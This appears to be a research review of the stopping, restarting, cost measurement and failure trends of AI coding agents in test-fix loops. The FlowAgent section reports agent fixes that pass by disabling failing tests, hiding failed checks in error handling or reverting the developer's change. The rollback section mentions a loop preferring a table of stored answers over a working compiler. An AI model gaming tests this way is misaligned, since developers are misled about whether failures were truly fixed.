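A lower cost per solved task does not always make up for solving fewer tasks. In the SWE-Bench Pro example, StopLoss saved about 45% of the total cost, net of monitoring, but lost 27.8% of the fixes. Using it there therefore leaves a user worse off if a fix is worth more than about 1.6 times the average cost of a fix without monitoring (0.45/0.278).

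### When restarting beats continuing

Restarting makes sense when a new run is more likely to succeed than the current one with the same additional resources. The theory comes from randomised search, where the same program can finish quickly or take extremely long depending on its random choices. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Luby and colleagues on heavy-tailed running times, where very long runs are unusually common. If the distribution of running times is known, the best plan is to restart after a fixed time. If it is unknown, a schedule of run lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on comes within a logarithmic factor of that plan.

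Suppose half of an agent's runs on a task begin with the right diagnosis and have a 50% chance of success in each round. The other half begin with a wrong one and never succeed. A new run has a 25% chance of success in its first round. After three failed rounds, a run has only an 11% chance of having the right diagnosis, so its next round has about a 6% chance of success.

If restarting takes no extra work, this agent should restart after every failed round and will need four rounds on average. If each new run must first read the project, and this takes as much work as two rounds, it is best to restart after the second or third failed round. The average is then ten rounds, including the reading. Without restarts, half of the runs would never finish.

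Restarting doesn't help if the agent's chance of success on a given task is the same in every round, even if the average success rate across many tasks falls in later rounds. If the agent gathers information in early rounds that makes later ones more likely to succeed, restarting does harm.

Srinivasan and colleagues found little benefit from early restarts in 147,002 recorded runs. They simulated stopping a run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded run on the same task, with a shared token limit. In 216 of 224 configurations, continuing the original run solved more tasks at a lower average cost than either of two restart policies. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, restarting the half of runs predicted least likely to succeed solved 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points fewer tasks than continuing.

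Two findings explain much of this. Different attempts at the same task mostly had the same outcome, so a new attempt was rarely much better. When outcomes did differ, the predictors could not distinguish, after 20,000 tokens, attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. A predictor that detects hard tasks can help decide when to give up, but a restart requires evidence that the current attempt is worse than a new one would be.

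These results are weaker evidence about restarting a loop that has been stuck for many rounds, because only a third of the runs in the largest dataset had edited any code by 20,000 tokens. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), restarting failed attempts at points with a high estimated benefit succeeded 39% of the time across 240 new runs, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But restarting every run at step 10 lowered expected success by 7 percentage points. A live harness would have to find the good restart points without knowing which runs will fail.

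### Keeping some of the old work

A restart loses less if the new agent can use the old edits. Wang and colleagues gave a new agent an empty context, the original code and a patch containing the previous edits, which the agent could inspect, apply or remove. They described the patch as unverified in the prompt. After an alarm, the harness let the old agent finish its current series of edits before saving them.

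With Qwen3.6-27B, restarts were triggered by a monitor set to tolerate stopping 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting with the stopped run's edits available raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8% and used 43.8% more tokens. Restarting without them raised it only to 66.8% and used 18.2% more tokens. The edits helped mainly when the monitor had stopped a run by mistake. Of those runs, 8.8% ended in failure after a restart with the edits available, compared with 27.5% after a restart without them.

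A rollback instead returns the project to an earlier saved version. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the rollback method in *AgentRewind* (2026) solved more tasks than either continuing or restarting with notes from earlier attempts. But choosing the right version is difficult. When Yang and colleagues returned to the last patch that had passed the agent's own tests, the share of solved tasks rose by at most 0.4 points. The version with the best visible score can also be the wrong choice. In one case, an outer loop selected a table of stored answers over a working C compiler.

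### A stronger model or a person

A stronger model can take over the task or advise the original agent. Wang and colleagues tested an existing method in which Claude Sonnet 4 watches for mistakes and sends the agent advice. With this advice, the weaker Qwen3.5-9B solved 52.4% of tasks, up from 48.2%, but the stronger Qwen3.6-27B solved 63.4%, down from 66.6%. They suggest that the advice disrupted Qwen3.6-27B's reasoning.

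Switching to a newer model may also help little. A newer Claude model solved few of the tasks that OpenHands had failed with an older one. No model can pass two tests that contradict each other, so the harness should check for such conflicts before switching to a better model.

A person can resolve such a conflict, but has limited time. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a large system at Google that hands its results to people. FlowAgent starts automatically when tests fail on a developer's change, before the change enters the shared code. Filters first exclude known flaky tests, tests that were already failing, changes made by automated tools, and changes with more than 100 files or 1,000 lines.

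The agent then has up to 30 minutes and 100 tool calls to find a fix. The time limit is short because half of developers edit their change again within 27.5 minutes of a test failure, and a fix that arrives later is often useless. FlowAgent's successful runs took a median of 9.9 minutes. Before showing a fix, the system confirms that the agent ran the tests in its last round, or runs them itself. It then discards the fix if the developer has already changed or submitted the code.

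Three experienced developers judged 131 of 195 suggested fixes (67%) to be correct. The table shows what happened after Google introduced the system company-wide in October 2025.

| Stage | Changes | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests failed | 2,567,829 | – |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 | 30% |
| It found a fix that passed the tests | 421,818 | 54% |
| It showed the fix to the developer | 295,508 | 70% |
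| The developer previewed the fix | 65,069 | 22% |
| The developer applied the fix | 28,554 | 44% |

Developers applied FlowAgent's fix on only 3.7% of the changes it attempted. That rate understates the benefit, because some developers read the explanation and typed a similar fix themselves. FlowAgent used 643 billion tokens in total, or about 22.5 million for each change on which a developer applied its fix.

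The final test run could not catch every bad fix. Some fixes set the test runner to ignore the failing test, hid a failed check inside error-handling code, or undid the developer's change, all of which can make the tests pass. Ziftci and colleagues are adding a step to detect removed tests and reversed changes, but at the time of the study the developer had to catch any bad fixes that passed the final run.

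Timing also affected whether people could use the agent's help. FlowAgent discarded 126,310 successful fixes because the developer had already moved on. One developer spent a day tracing a problem by hand before noticing that the agent had already explained it correctly.

### Signals and errors

The measures respond to different signals and tend to fail in different ways:

| Measure | Signal that triggers it | Characteristic error |
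|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The run reaches a limit on rounds, tokens, time or money | Cuts off a slow run that would have succeeded |
| Repeated-state detection | The same code, failures or commands recur | Misses a stall with varied edits, or flags a sensible rerun |
| Rollback to the best checkpoint | The current version does worse than a saved one | Restores a version that merely satisfies weak tests |
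| Fresh start | A new run has better prospects than the current one | Discards useful work or repeats the same failure |
| Stronger model | The cheaper model keeps failing on a task that seems solvable | Pays more without removing the cause of failure |
| Handing over to a person | The requirements conflict, or the agent has a result that needs approval | Reaches the person too late, or takes up time with a bad fix |

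Claude Code's documentation describes a turn limit, and OpenHands' documentation describes a detector for repeated states. As documented, neither mechanism weighs the next round's chance of success against its cost, so users have to do this themselves when they choose a limit. A team that keeps logs can estimate the chance of success for each round from the share of still-failing runs that the round fixed.

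## How should the cost per resolved failure be measured?

The logs that show each round's chance of success can also show what a fix costs. The cost per resolved failure is

total spending, failed runs included / failures that the agent fixed and that stayed fixed

Two teams could apply this formula to the same agent and get very different results if they define failures, fixes and costs differently or stop unsuccessful runs at different points.

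### What counts as one failure

One fault can break many tests. *FC-SWE* describes a task in the web framework Django, where a routine crashed because it set a variable only inside a loop that sometimes never ran. One agent moved the assignment before the loop, which fixed the crash but broke 30 other tests, because the loop also had to reset the variable on every pass. Another agent kept the assignment in the loop and added a copy before it, which fixed the crash without breaking anything.

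Suppose it then costs $3 to have an agent restore the missing line. Counting failing tests would give 30 fixes at 10 cents each, while counting faults would give one fix at $3. Counting tests also rewards an agent for breaking code and then repairing it.

Counting faults is better, but nobody knows at the start how many faults are causing a set of failing tests. A workable rule is to choose the unit before the agent starts. One bug report, or one failed test run on a developer's change, then counts as one failure, however many tests are failing. If the agent breaks other tests, repairing them adds to the cost of that failure but not to the number of fixes.

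### What counts as resolved

A failure should count as resolved only if the run reaches a stable pass, causes no regressions, and passes the held-out tests. The patch that moved the line in Django doesn't count, because it broke other tests.

The failure must also not return within a set period, such as 30 days. This condition takes some judgment, because a test can fail again for reasons unrelated to the fix, such as a new requirement. A team also can't count a failure as resolved until the period ends.

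Most companies don't have held-out tests, but they could use tests that a developer writes separately, as long as the agent never sees the results. *FC-SWE* recommends separating the tests that guide an agent from those that judge its final code, although its own experiments used the same benchmark tests for both. Its results therefore show what an agent can do with unusually good feedback.

### Which costs to include

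Token cost is the easiest part to record. New input, cached input and output have different prices, so the log should record them separately. For engineers on a flat subscription, a team can calculate what their tokens would have cost at the provider's list prices. *Robo-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in robot software, reports costs this way.

Checking also costs money. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents repaired violations of coding rules, with or without feedback from an outside checker. Feedback raised the cost per change, including the cost of the checker, from $0.18 to $0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from $0.91 to $1.73 for Claude Fable 5.1. Between 13% and 42% of the increase came from a check for deletions. A team that recorded only the repair agent's tokens would miss such costs and the computing time for test runs.

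Human review can easily cost more than everything else. If an agent spends $1 on a fix and a developer who earns $100 an hour reviews it for six minutes, the total cost is $11. The total should also include the cost of reviewing bad fixes.

Some researchers leave failed runs out of the average cost. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), which compares ways of giving agents access to tools, calculates costs only for runs that completed the task and reports the cost of failure separately. It argues that averaging the two together describes neither. In its data, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510.

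This is a good argument against a simple average over all runs. But a team budgeting for each fix has to include the failed runs, because it can't pay for only the successful ones. Reporting both figures takes no extra work.

### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a very similar measure for language models in general. For one model and one problem, the cost-of-pass is

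*v* = *C*/*R*

where *C* is the expected cost of one attempt and *R* is the probability that an attempt produces a correct answer. If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/*R* of them on average. A model that charges 20 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time therefore has a cost-of-pass of 80 cents. If it can never solve the problem, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

The idea comes from economics. In 1957, Farrell compared producers by the lowest cost at which they could make a given output. In 1977, Aigner and colleagues added chance, so that the same inputs could produce different outputs. Erol and colleagues treat a language model as a producer whose goods are sometimes defective.

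Researchers who test optimisation programs, which search for the best solution to a numerical problem, have long used the same calculation. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) defines a program's average runtime as the effort spent in all its trials, successful or not, divided by the number of successes, and traces the measure back to 1997.

The cost-of-pass is calculated for one problem at a time, whereas the cost per resolved failure is usually calculated across many. Hu and colleagues pooled 300 SWE-bench tasks when they applied the cost-of-pass to coding agents. Claude Code cost 52 cents per task and solved 76.67% of them, which gives 68 cents per solved task. A pooled figure stays finite even if the agent can never solve some of the tasks, but it is a poor guide to the cost of solving the tasks that remain.

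If every attempt at every task in *FC-SWE* had the same chance of success as the average first attempt, the trained agent would have solved 99.7% of the tasks within eleven attempts, instead of the 70.7% it did solve.

Estimating *R* separately for each task avoids the pooling problem but takes many runs. An agent that fails all three of its runs on a task has an infinite estimated cost-of-pass, yet its true chance of success could be as high as 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Hansen and colleagues point out that even 4 successes in 15 trials are not significantly better than none in 15.

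### How a budget cap changes the result

Suppose an agent faces 100 failures. It fixes 80 of them for $1 each and can never fix the other 20, so it works on those until it reaches the cap.

| | $5 cap | $20 cap | $20 cap, 8 fixes fail again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 80 fixes | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Spent on the other 20 | $100 | $400 | $400 |
| Lasting fixes | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Cost per resolved failure | $2.25 | $6.00 | $6.67 |
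| Median successful run | $1 | $1 | $1 |

Raising the spending cap per failure from $5 to $20 increases the cost per resolved failure from $2.25 to $6.00, even though the agent fixes the same failures. For every four failures it fixes, there is one it can't fix and spends the full cap on, so each extra dollar of cap adds 25 cents to the cost per resolved failure. The median cost of a successful run leaves out both the $400 spent on failures the agent never fixed and the eight fixes that didn't last. Counting only lasting fixes raises the cost to $6.67 each, which doesn't include the cost of fixing those eight again.

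Hansen and colleagues also warn that average runtime can depend heavily on when unsuccessful trials end. They add that the result is likely to be too pessimistic when a benchmark imposes a budget and a program succeeds less than half the time.

Different caps can distort a comparison between agents. In *Robo-SWE*, every attempt had a one-hour limit, but only the Claude Code attempts also had a $20 cost cap. Of the 236 tasks, 81 remained unresolved in all 15 runs of the five main combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort. Any difference in how long the agents could work on those tasks would affect their cost per resolved task.

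A low cost per resolved failure isn't always a good sign either. Suppose the $20 cap also lets the agent fix 10 of the 20 hard failures, at $10 each. Total spending is then $380 for 90 fixes, or $4.22 each, which looks worse than the $2.25 under the $5 cap. But if a developer has to repair whatever the agent leaves, at $50 per failure, clearing all 100 costs $880 with the $20 cap and $1,180 with the $5 cap. Erol and colleagues similarly include a human expert among the available options, which also keeps the cost of a problem finite when no model can solve it.

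### What each extra fix costs

The marginal cost, which is the extra spending divided by the extra fixes, shows whether raising a cap is worthwhile. In the last example, the higher cap costs $200 more and produces 10 more fixes, so each extra fix costs $20, less than the developer's $50.

*FC-SWE* reports its results in enough detail to calculate the cost per resolved failure for a real agent. The table gives costs in millions of tokens. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

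| Attempts allowed | Tasks resolved | Average cost per fix | Cost per extra fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7% | 4.5 | – |
| 2 | 52.8% | 6.0 | 11 |
| 3 | 57.1% | 7.3 | 23 |
| 5 | 63.0% | 9.4 | 31 |
| 8 | 67.9% | 12.1 | 46 |
| 11 | 70.7% | 14.4 | 69 |

With eleven attempts, the agent uses an average of 14.4 million tokens per fix, but the last three attempts use 69 million per additional fix. Looking only at the average would probably lead someone to let the agent continue for too long. The token counts are partly estimates and exclude the cost of running the tests after each attempt.

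In the same data, unequal caps on attempts can reverse a ranking. The model without the additional training uses 8.4 million tokens per fix with one attempt, so it appears more efficient than the trained model, which uses 14.4 million with eleven. With equal caps, the trained model uses fewer tokens per fix. It uses about half as many when each model gets one attempt, and 14.4 million against 23.8 million when each gets eleven.

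Agents can also be compared fairly by how many tokens each needs to reach the same success rate. Hansen and colleagues prefer fixed targets to fixed budgets because fixed targets support statements like "twice as fast". To resolve at least 60% of the tasks, the trained model needed 5.1 million tokens per task and the untrained one needed 13.6 million.

### Survival curves for runs

Runs that are still failing at their cap are censored, which makes the time to a fix harder to calculate. Leaving them out makes the agent look faster than it is, because only the quick successes remain. Counting the cap as the time of success is also wrong, because these runs had not passed by then.

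Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier survival curve, which shows the share of patients who have survived to each point in time. For a test-fix loop, the event is a success instead of a death, so the curve shows the share of runs still failing after each round, and a steep fall means that many runs succeed within a few rounds.

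Each step of the curve uses only the runs that are still going:

share still failing after a round = share before it × (1 − runs fixed in it / runs still going)

Suppose 200 runs are alike except that the harness randomly caps half of them at two rounds and the other half at four.

| Round | Runs still going | Fixed in this round | Success chance | Share still failing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
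| 1 | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 120 | 36 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 42 | 7 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 35 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

After round two, 84 runs are still failing, and 42 of them reach their cap, so they count in the calculation for the first two rounds and then drop out. Of the 200 runs, 128 (64%) succeed, but the curve estimates that 70% would have succeeded if all of them had been allowed four rounds. The estimate is correct here, since 70 of the 100 runs with the longer cap succeeded.

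The median is the round at which the curve falls below one half, which is round two in this example. The ordinary mean can't be calculated because nobody knows how many rounds the remaining 30% would take. Researchers can instead calculate a restricted mean, the average number of rounds used up to a fixed limit. With a limit of four rounds, it is 1 + 0.60 + 0.42 + 0.35, or about 2.4.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these methods to language-model agents, but the event it tracks is a particular action that ends the episode, not a successful repair. It censors runs at step 20 if the agent never takes this action. It also estimates how the model and the experimental conditions change the chance of the event at each step. Researchers could do the same for successful repairs.

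The end of a curve is often based on very few runs, so it needs confidence intervals. Clark and colleagues suggest ending the plot early when the intervals become very wide.

### Why stopping for lack of progress biases the curve

The curve is reliable only if the runs that stop early have the same prospects as those that continue. Clark and colleagues call this uninformative censoring, which is violated, for example, when patients leave a trial because their condition is getting worse. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, which examines COVID-19 data, warns that survival estimates can be biased if those who drop out face different risks.

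Random caps meet this condition. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) explains that fixed step or compute budgets also meet it, but that a monitor violates it by stopping runs that look likely to fail.

To see how large the bias can be, suppose all 200 runs have a cap of four rounds, but after round two the harness stops 42 of the 84 failing runs for lack of progress. Suppose also that none of these 42 would ever have succeeded. Without the early stops, the 84 runs would have produced 14 successes in round three and 10 in round four, leaving 30% of the original 200 still failing. With them, the same 24 successes come from only 42 runs. The chance of success in round three then appears to be 14/42, or 33%, instead of 14/84, or 17%. The curve ends with 18% of runs still failing instead of 30%, so the agent appears to fix 82% of failures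 instead of 70%.

A team can avoid this by letting a random sample of the flagged runs continue to the normal cap. If that costs too much, it can count every stopped run as a permanent failure, which gives a pessimistic estimate. It should do the same when an agent gives up or wrongly declares that it has finished, since those runs end without a fix.

The curve should also use the same unit as the cap. If the cap is in dollars, runs with expensive rounds stop after fewer rounds, and those runs may be the harder ones. A curve plotted against rounds would then be biased, even though every run has the same cap. Plotting against dollars spent would avoid this bias.

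### Two measures of waste

The share of spending that goes to unresolved failures is easy to calculate from the same records. In the example with 100 failures, it is 56% with the $5 cap and 83% with the $20 cap. This share depends on the cap as much as the cost per resolved failure does, so a report should always state the cap beside it.

The rate of returns to earlier states, meaning the share of rounds that end in a state the run has already been in and left, measures cycling more directly. A round that leaves the state unchanged counts as part of a stall, not as a return. In the six-round trace of the receipt program, the sets of failing tests after rounds four, five and six had all occurred before, so the rate is 3 in 6. Counting only exact repeats of the code would give a lower rate, because the agent wrote a new function in round five. Reporting both rates helps because a set of one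 or two failing tests can recur by chance.

### A study that could detect a trend

To study whether loops are getting worse or better, researchers would have to repeat the same measurement, perhaps every three months, on two groups of tasks. A fixed group allows direct comparison between dates, but newer models may have been trained on its solutions. A group of recent failures, replaced at every date, avoids this problem but may be easier or harder than the previous group. To correct for that, the researchers can run one old, openly available model on every new group. If its success rate falls, the tasks have probably become harder.

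New models and new harnesses often appear together, so to separate their effects, the study should also run the new model in the old harness and the old model in the new one, with the same cap for every combination. Because a price cut could otherwise look like a better agent, the study should use the same price list for every date, adding each new model at its launch price, and report rounds and tokens as well as dollars.

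Several runs per task are necessary because agents vary a lot from run to run. When Hu and colleagues ran Claude Code three times on the same 200 tasks, it cost 60, 53 and 52 cents per task. Across eight combinations of agent and benchmark, the cost per solved task typically varied by 2% to 10% between identical runs. They treat a difference between two set-ups as real if it exceeds

1.645 × *s* × √(1/*R* + 1/3)

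where *s* is the standard deviation between identical runs, *R* is the number of runs of the new set-up and the 3 stands for three runs of the old one. With a variation of 10%, a single new run has to differ by about 19%, and three new runs by about 13%. A steady change of 5% per quarter could easily go unnoticed for half a year.

More runs of the same tasks don't help if those tasks are unusual. *Robo-SWE* deals with this by drawing 2,000 random samples from its own tasks, with replacement, and calculating an interval from how much the results vary between samples. If the interval is too wide, the study needs more tasks.

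Hu and colleagues estimated that 96 runs through their sets of 100 or 200 tasks would cost about $7,500. At that rate, testing four combinations three times on two sets, or 24 runs, would cost roughly $1,900 per date. They capped spending at only $3 and $5 per task, so a study of long loops would cost more.

For every round, the log should record:

- a fingerprint of the code and, separately, of the test files, so that returns to earlier states and edited tests are easy to find
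- the full set of failing tests, and the results of any reruns without edits
- tokens of each type, computing time and money spent
- the reason for ending the run, if this was the last round

Agents can run the same test through different commands, so these runs need to be recognised as the same test. Hu and colleagues' software does this by extracting the test's name and ignoring display options. The reason an attempt stopped also matters, because an interruption at the model provider is not evidence of how well the agent works. *Robo-SWE* replaced 14 attempts interrupted this way, including four whose patches had passed. Excluding only the unsuccessful ones would have favoured the agents.

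The researchers should also decide before the first run which result would count as a trend, such as a change in the share of runs still failing after 20 rounds. With so many measures to choose from, one will probably change by chance.

### What a company's token bill can show

Most companies don't keep such a log, but they do know how many tokens their engineers use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared engineers' token use with their commits, the changes they saved to the project's version history. The study covered 404 engineers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, over five weeks in summer 2026.

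Token use was only weakly connected to engineers' activity. In weeks when engineers used twice their usual number of tokens, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. Commits, changed lines and two other measures of activity explained 38% of the differences in token use between engineers and 13% of the changes from week to week.

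The data can't show whether failed loops account for the rest. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to about two fifths of token use did not vary with the week's commits. That is an upper limit on use without a commit, and it includes research, planning, prototypes and the fixed token overhead of using an agent at all. In a separate survey, technical staff reported using coding agents for something other than coding in 89% of their evaluations. Some waste is likely, since wrong or low-quality output was the most common complaint about lost time, in 49% of 67 answers.

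In weeks when engineers used more tokens than their commits predicted, 31% of their calls to the agent came in sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18% in other weeks. This could mean that agents were stuck or that the engineers were doing larger jobs. The company's records don't include test results or the purpose of each session.

Company totals are still useful for budgeting. An engineer's total over five weeks is a fairly stable guide to their later use, and the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens. But a rising total doesn't show that loops are failing more often. In this study, engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they used a newly released model.

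### Cost per merged change

Some companies divide their token bill by the number of merged changes, which are those that developers accept into the shared code. This measure is better than the bill alone. It includes the cost of failed runs, it covers real work, and somebody has usually reviewed each change.

A high cost per merged change does not necessarily mean that agents are failing more. Agarwal and colleagues cite one vendor's report in which the heaviest users merged nearly three times as many changes per week as the lightest, at about 300 times the cost per change. Another vendor found that merged output per dollar fell by about 70% during 2026. In both cases, engineers may have been using agents for harder work, or for work that never leads to a merged change.

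Cost per merged change counts all token spending, including spending on failed attempts, and all merged changes, including those developers wrote by hand. It can therefore understate a decline in the agent's performance. Suppose an agent fixes 80 of 100 failures at $1 each and spends $20 on each of the other 20, which developers then fix by hand. All 100 fixes are merged, so the cost per merged change is $4.80, while the cost per failure the agent resolves is $6.00. If the agent fixes only 60, the cost per merged change rises by 79%, to $8.60, while the cost per resolved failure rises by 139%, to $14.33. The more failures developers fix by hand, the more the cost per merged change understates the agent's cost per resolved failure.

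A developer can also merge the same work as one large change or five small ones, which alters the cost per change. That cost falls in busy weeks even if the agent is no more efficient. At JetBrains, engineers used only 20% more tokens in weeks when they made twice their usual number of commits, so their tokens per commit were 40% lower. When Agarwal and colleagues ranked engineers by tokens per commit, only half of those in the top tenth in odd weeks were also in the top tenth in even weeks.

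They recommend recording which task each agent session serves. A company could then add up the cost of every session on a task, including abandoned ones, and count the task as resolved only if the agent's change was merged and the failure did not return. That would be close to the cost per resolved failure, with the developer's review replacing held-out tests.

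## Is non-convergence a general trend?

A company whose token bill is rising may suspect that its coding agents are getting stuck more often. That suspicion could mean any of four things, and each can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Loops often fail to converge | The outcomes of a representative set of runs at one date |
| A growing share of loops fail to converge | The same measurement at several dates, with comparable tasks and caps |
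| Failed loops take a growing share of spending | Spending split by outcome, at several dates |
| Fixing a given failure costs more than before | The cost per resolved failure on the same tasks, at several dates |

### How often loops fail

Agents often fail on hard benchmarks. In *Robo-SWE*, 81 of the 236 tasks were not resolved in any run and another 72 had mixed results, even though the agents used models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) reports an average resolve rate of 31.5%. The best combination of harness and model, OpenCode with Kimi K3, reached 49.7%.

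These percentages probably make agents look worse than they are in ordinary work, because benchmarks need tasks hard enough to distinguish between agents. They also count all unresolved tasks, including many where the agent passed the visible tests and wrongly treated the task as finished. Google's FlowAgent found no passing fix in 46% of its attempts at real test failures, which is more direct evidence, although its 30-minute limit probably ended some attempts early. Nobody appears to have measured how often these loops fail across coding work in general.

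### Are failures becoming more common?

Newer models mostly do better on the same tasks. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested 15 combinations of agent and model on developing existing software through a series of milestones that build on one another. The Claude 4.6 models did significantly better than the 4.5 versions, and GPT-5.3-Codex improved substantially on its predecessors. Even the best combination fully resolved only about 13% of milestones, mostly early ones. Agents did much better when they attempted each milestone separately, so errors in their earlier code seem to explain much of the difficulty.

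But people don't keep giving agents the same tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) discusses the length of task that leading agents complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. This length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. A team that always gave its agents tasks of this length would see half its runs fail, however much the agents improved. If the team's tasks grew slightly faster than this, its failure rate would rise.

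### A compiler built in an endless loop

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes asking successive Claude models to write a C compiler from scratch. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working one. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux.

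Sixteen agents worked in parallel on the Opus 4.6 version of the compiler, each in an outer loop like the Ralph Wiggum loop, with no stopping condition. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The resulting 100,000-line compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents needed help, and Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback. Near the end, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to keep such changes out. They also got stuck compiling Linux, which is effectively one enormous test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

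Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test harness compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, the harness could compile more of the files with GCC to narrow down the fault. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time.

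Progress still levelled off. Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations, but new features and bug fixes frequently broke something else. One remaining limitation involves the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on x86 computers. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for it, over the 32-kilobyte limit, so it uses GCC for this step. With a strong test suite, the agents made a lot of progress but did not reach a stable pass on everything Carlini wanted. Carlini gives only total costs, so we can't tell how much of the $20,000 went on stuck sessions.

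### Code that gets harder to extend

Agents may generally do worse as a project grows. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new conversation, reads a new specification and extends its own earlier code. It never sees the tests. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files, and the next checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, so an agent that wrote its first version for Python alone has a lot to rewrite.

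The average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold between the first and last checkpoints, while the pass rate on core tests, which cover what the current specification explicitly describes, fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem.

The researchers also measured what they call structural erosion, the tendency of complexity to pile up in a few functions. They give each function a mass of

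complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 4, and one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 16. The small ones have a mass of 20 each and the large one has 160, so erosion is 160/360, or 44%.

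Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-maintained Python projects. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues tried one prompt that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a written plan. Both prompts produced cleaner code at first, but the code then usually deteriorated at about the same rate as without them. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code got cleaner over time with the list of bad habits. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average and slightly lowered the share of checkpoints at which every test passed.

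The agents got no test results from the benchmark, so these were not test-fix loops. The decline also happened over the course of a project, not from one year to the next. Later checkpoints may also be harder or more expensive because there is more code to read and change. The benchmark can't separate this effect from damage the agents did earlier, because no agent started a late checkpoint from clean code. In *EVOCODE-BENCH*, agents that started from clean code could solve more than half of the requests they had failed, so their own code was probably part of the problem here too. Such damage could cause a real trend if agents spend more and more of their time repairing other agents' code, but nobody has shown that it does.

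### Does the same fix cost more than before?

Updating the harness can make an agent use more resources for the same fix. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of the harness Qwen Code with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. With each release, the agent attempted 50 SWE-bench tasks twice and had ten minutes per attempt.

The resolve rate averaged 30.5% with no significant trend, but token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. If the resolve rate stayed at its average, token use per resolved task rose from about 1.3 million to 2.2 million.

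Releases that used more tokens did not resolve more tasks (the correlation was −0.02). Agents used an average of 697,700 tokens on unresolved tasks, 2.7 times the 258,700 they used on resolved ones. At the average resolve rate, about 86% of all tokens went to unresolved tasks. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that failing runs get trapped in fruitless rounds of editing, testing and reading. That is plausible, but they did not measure it, and harder tasks would use more tokens even without such loops, which would explain some of the difference.

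Token use also changed abruptly between some releases. Version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and used 52% more tokens, with the same resolve rate of 26%. It included rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool output to the model. Between versions 0.2.3 and 0.3.0, token use rose by 131% and the resolve rate rose from 26% to 33%. The higher resolve rate may be due to chance. The two runs of each task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time, which implies that chance often moves the difference in resolve rate between two releases by 3 or 4 percentage points, and occasionally by 7.

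The later releases made 18% more model calls per task and started with a prompt about 8% longer. Under the earlier formula for a growing conversation, these two changes would raise token use by at most about 39%, but it actually rose by about 70%. Each call therefore probably also added more text to the conversation.

This is a clear case of the same fixes taking more tokens, but only for one harness and one model. Most users change models as well as harnesses, and developers may design new releases for newer models. The study also pools all releases when it compares resolved and unresolved tasks, so we can't tell whether failed runs used a growing share of the tokens.

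*SlopCodeBench* allows a comparison between models instead. The last column below, calculated from the benchmark's results, is each model's total cost divided by the number of checkpoints at which its code passed every test, including tests from earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Checkpoints solved | Cost per checkpoint | Cost per solved checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | $2.53 | $27 |
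| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | $3.17 | $33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | $2.17 | $27 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | $0.85 | $9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | $0.66 | $6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | $0.72 | $7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | $1.51 | $10 |

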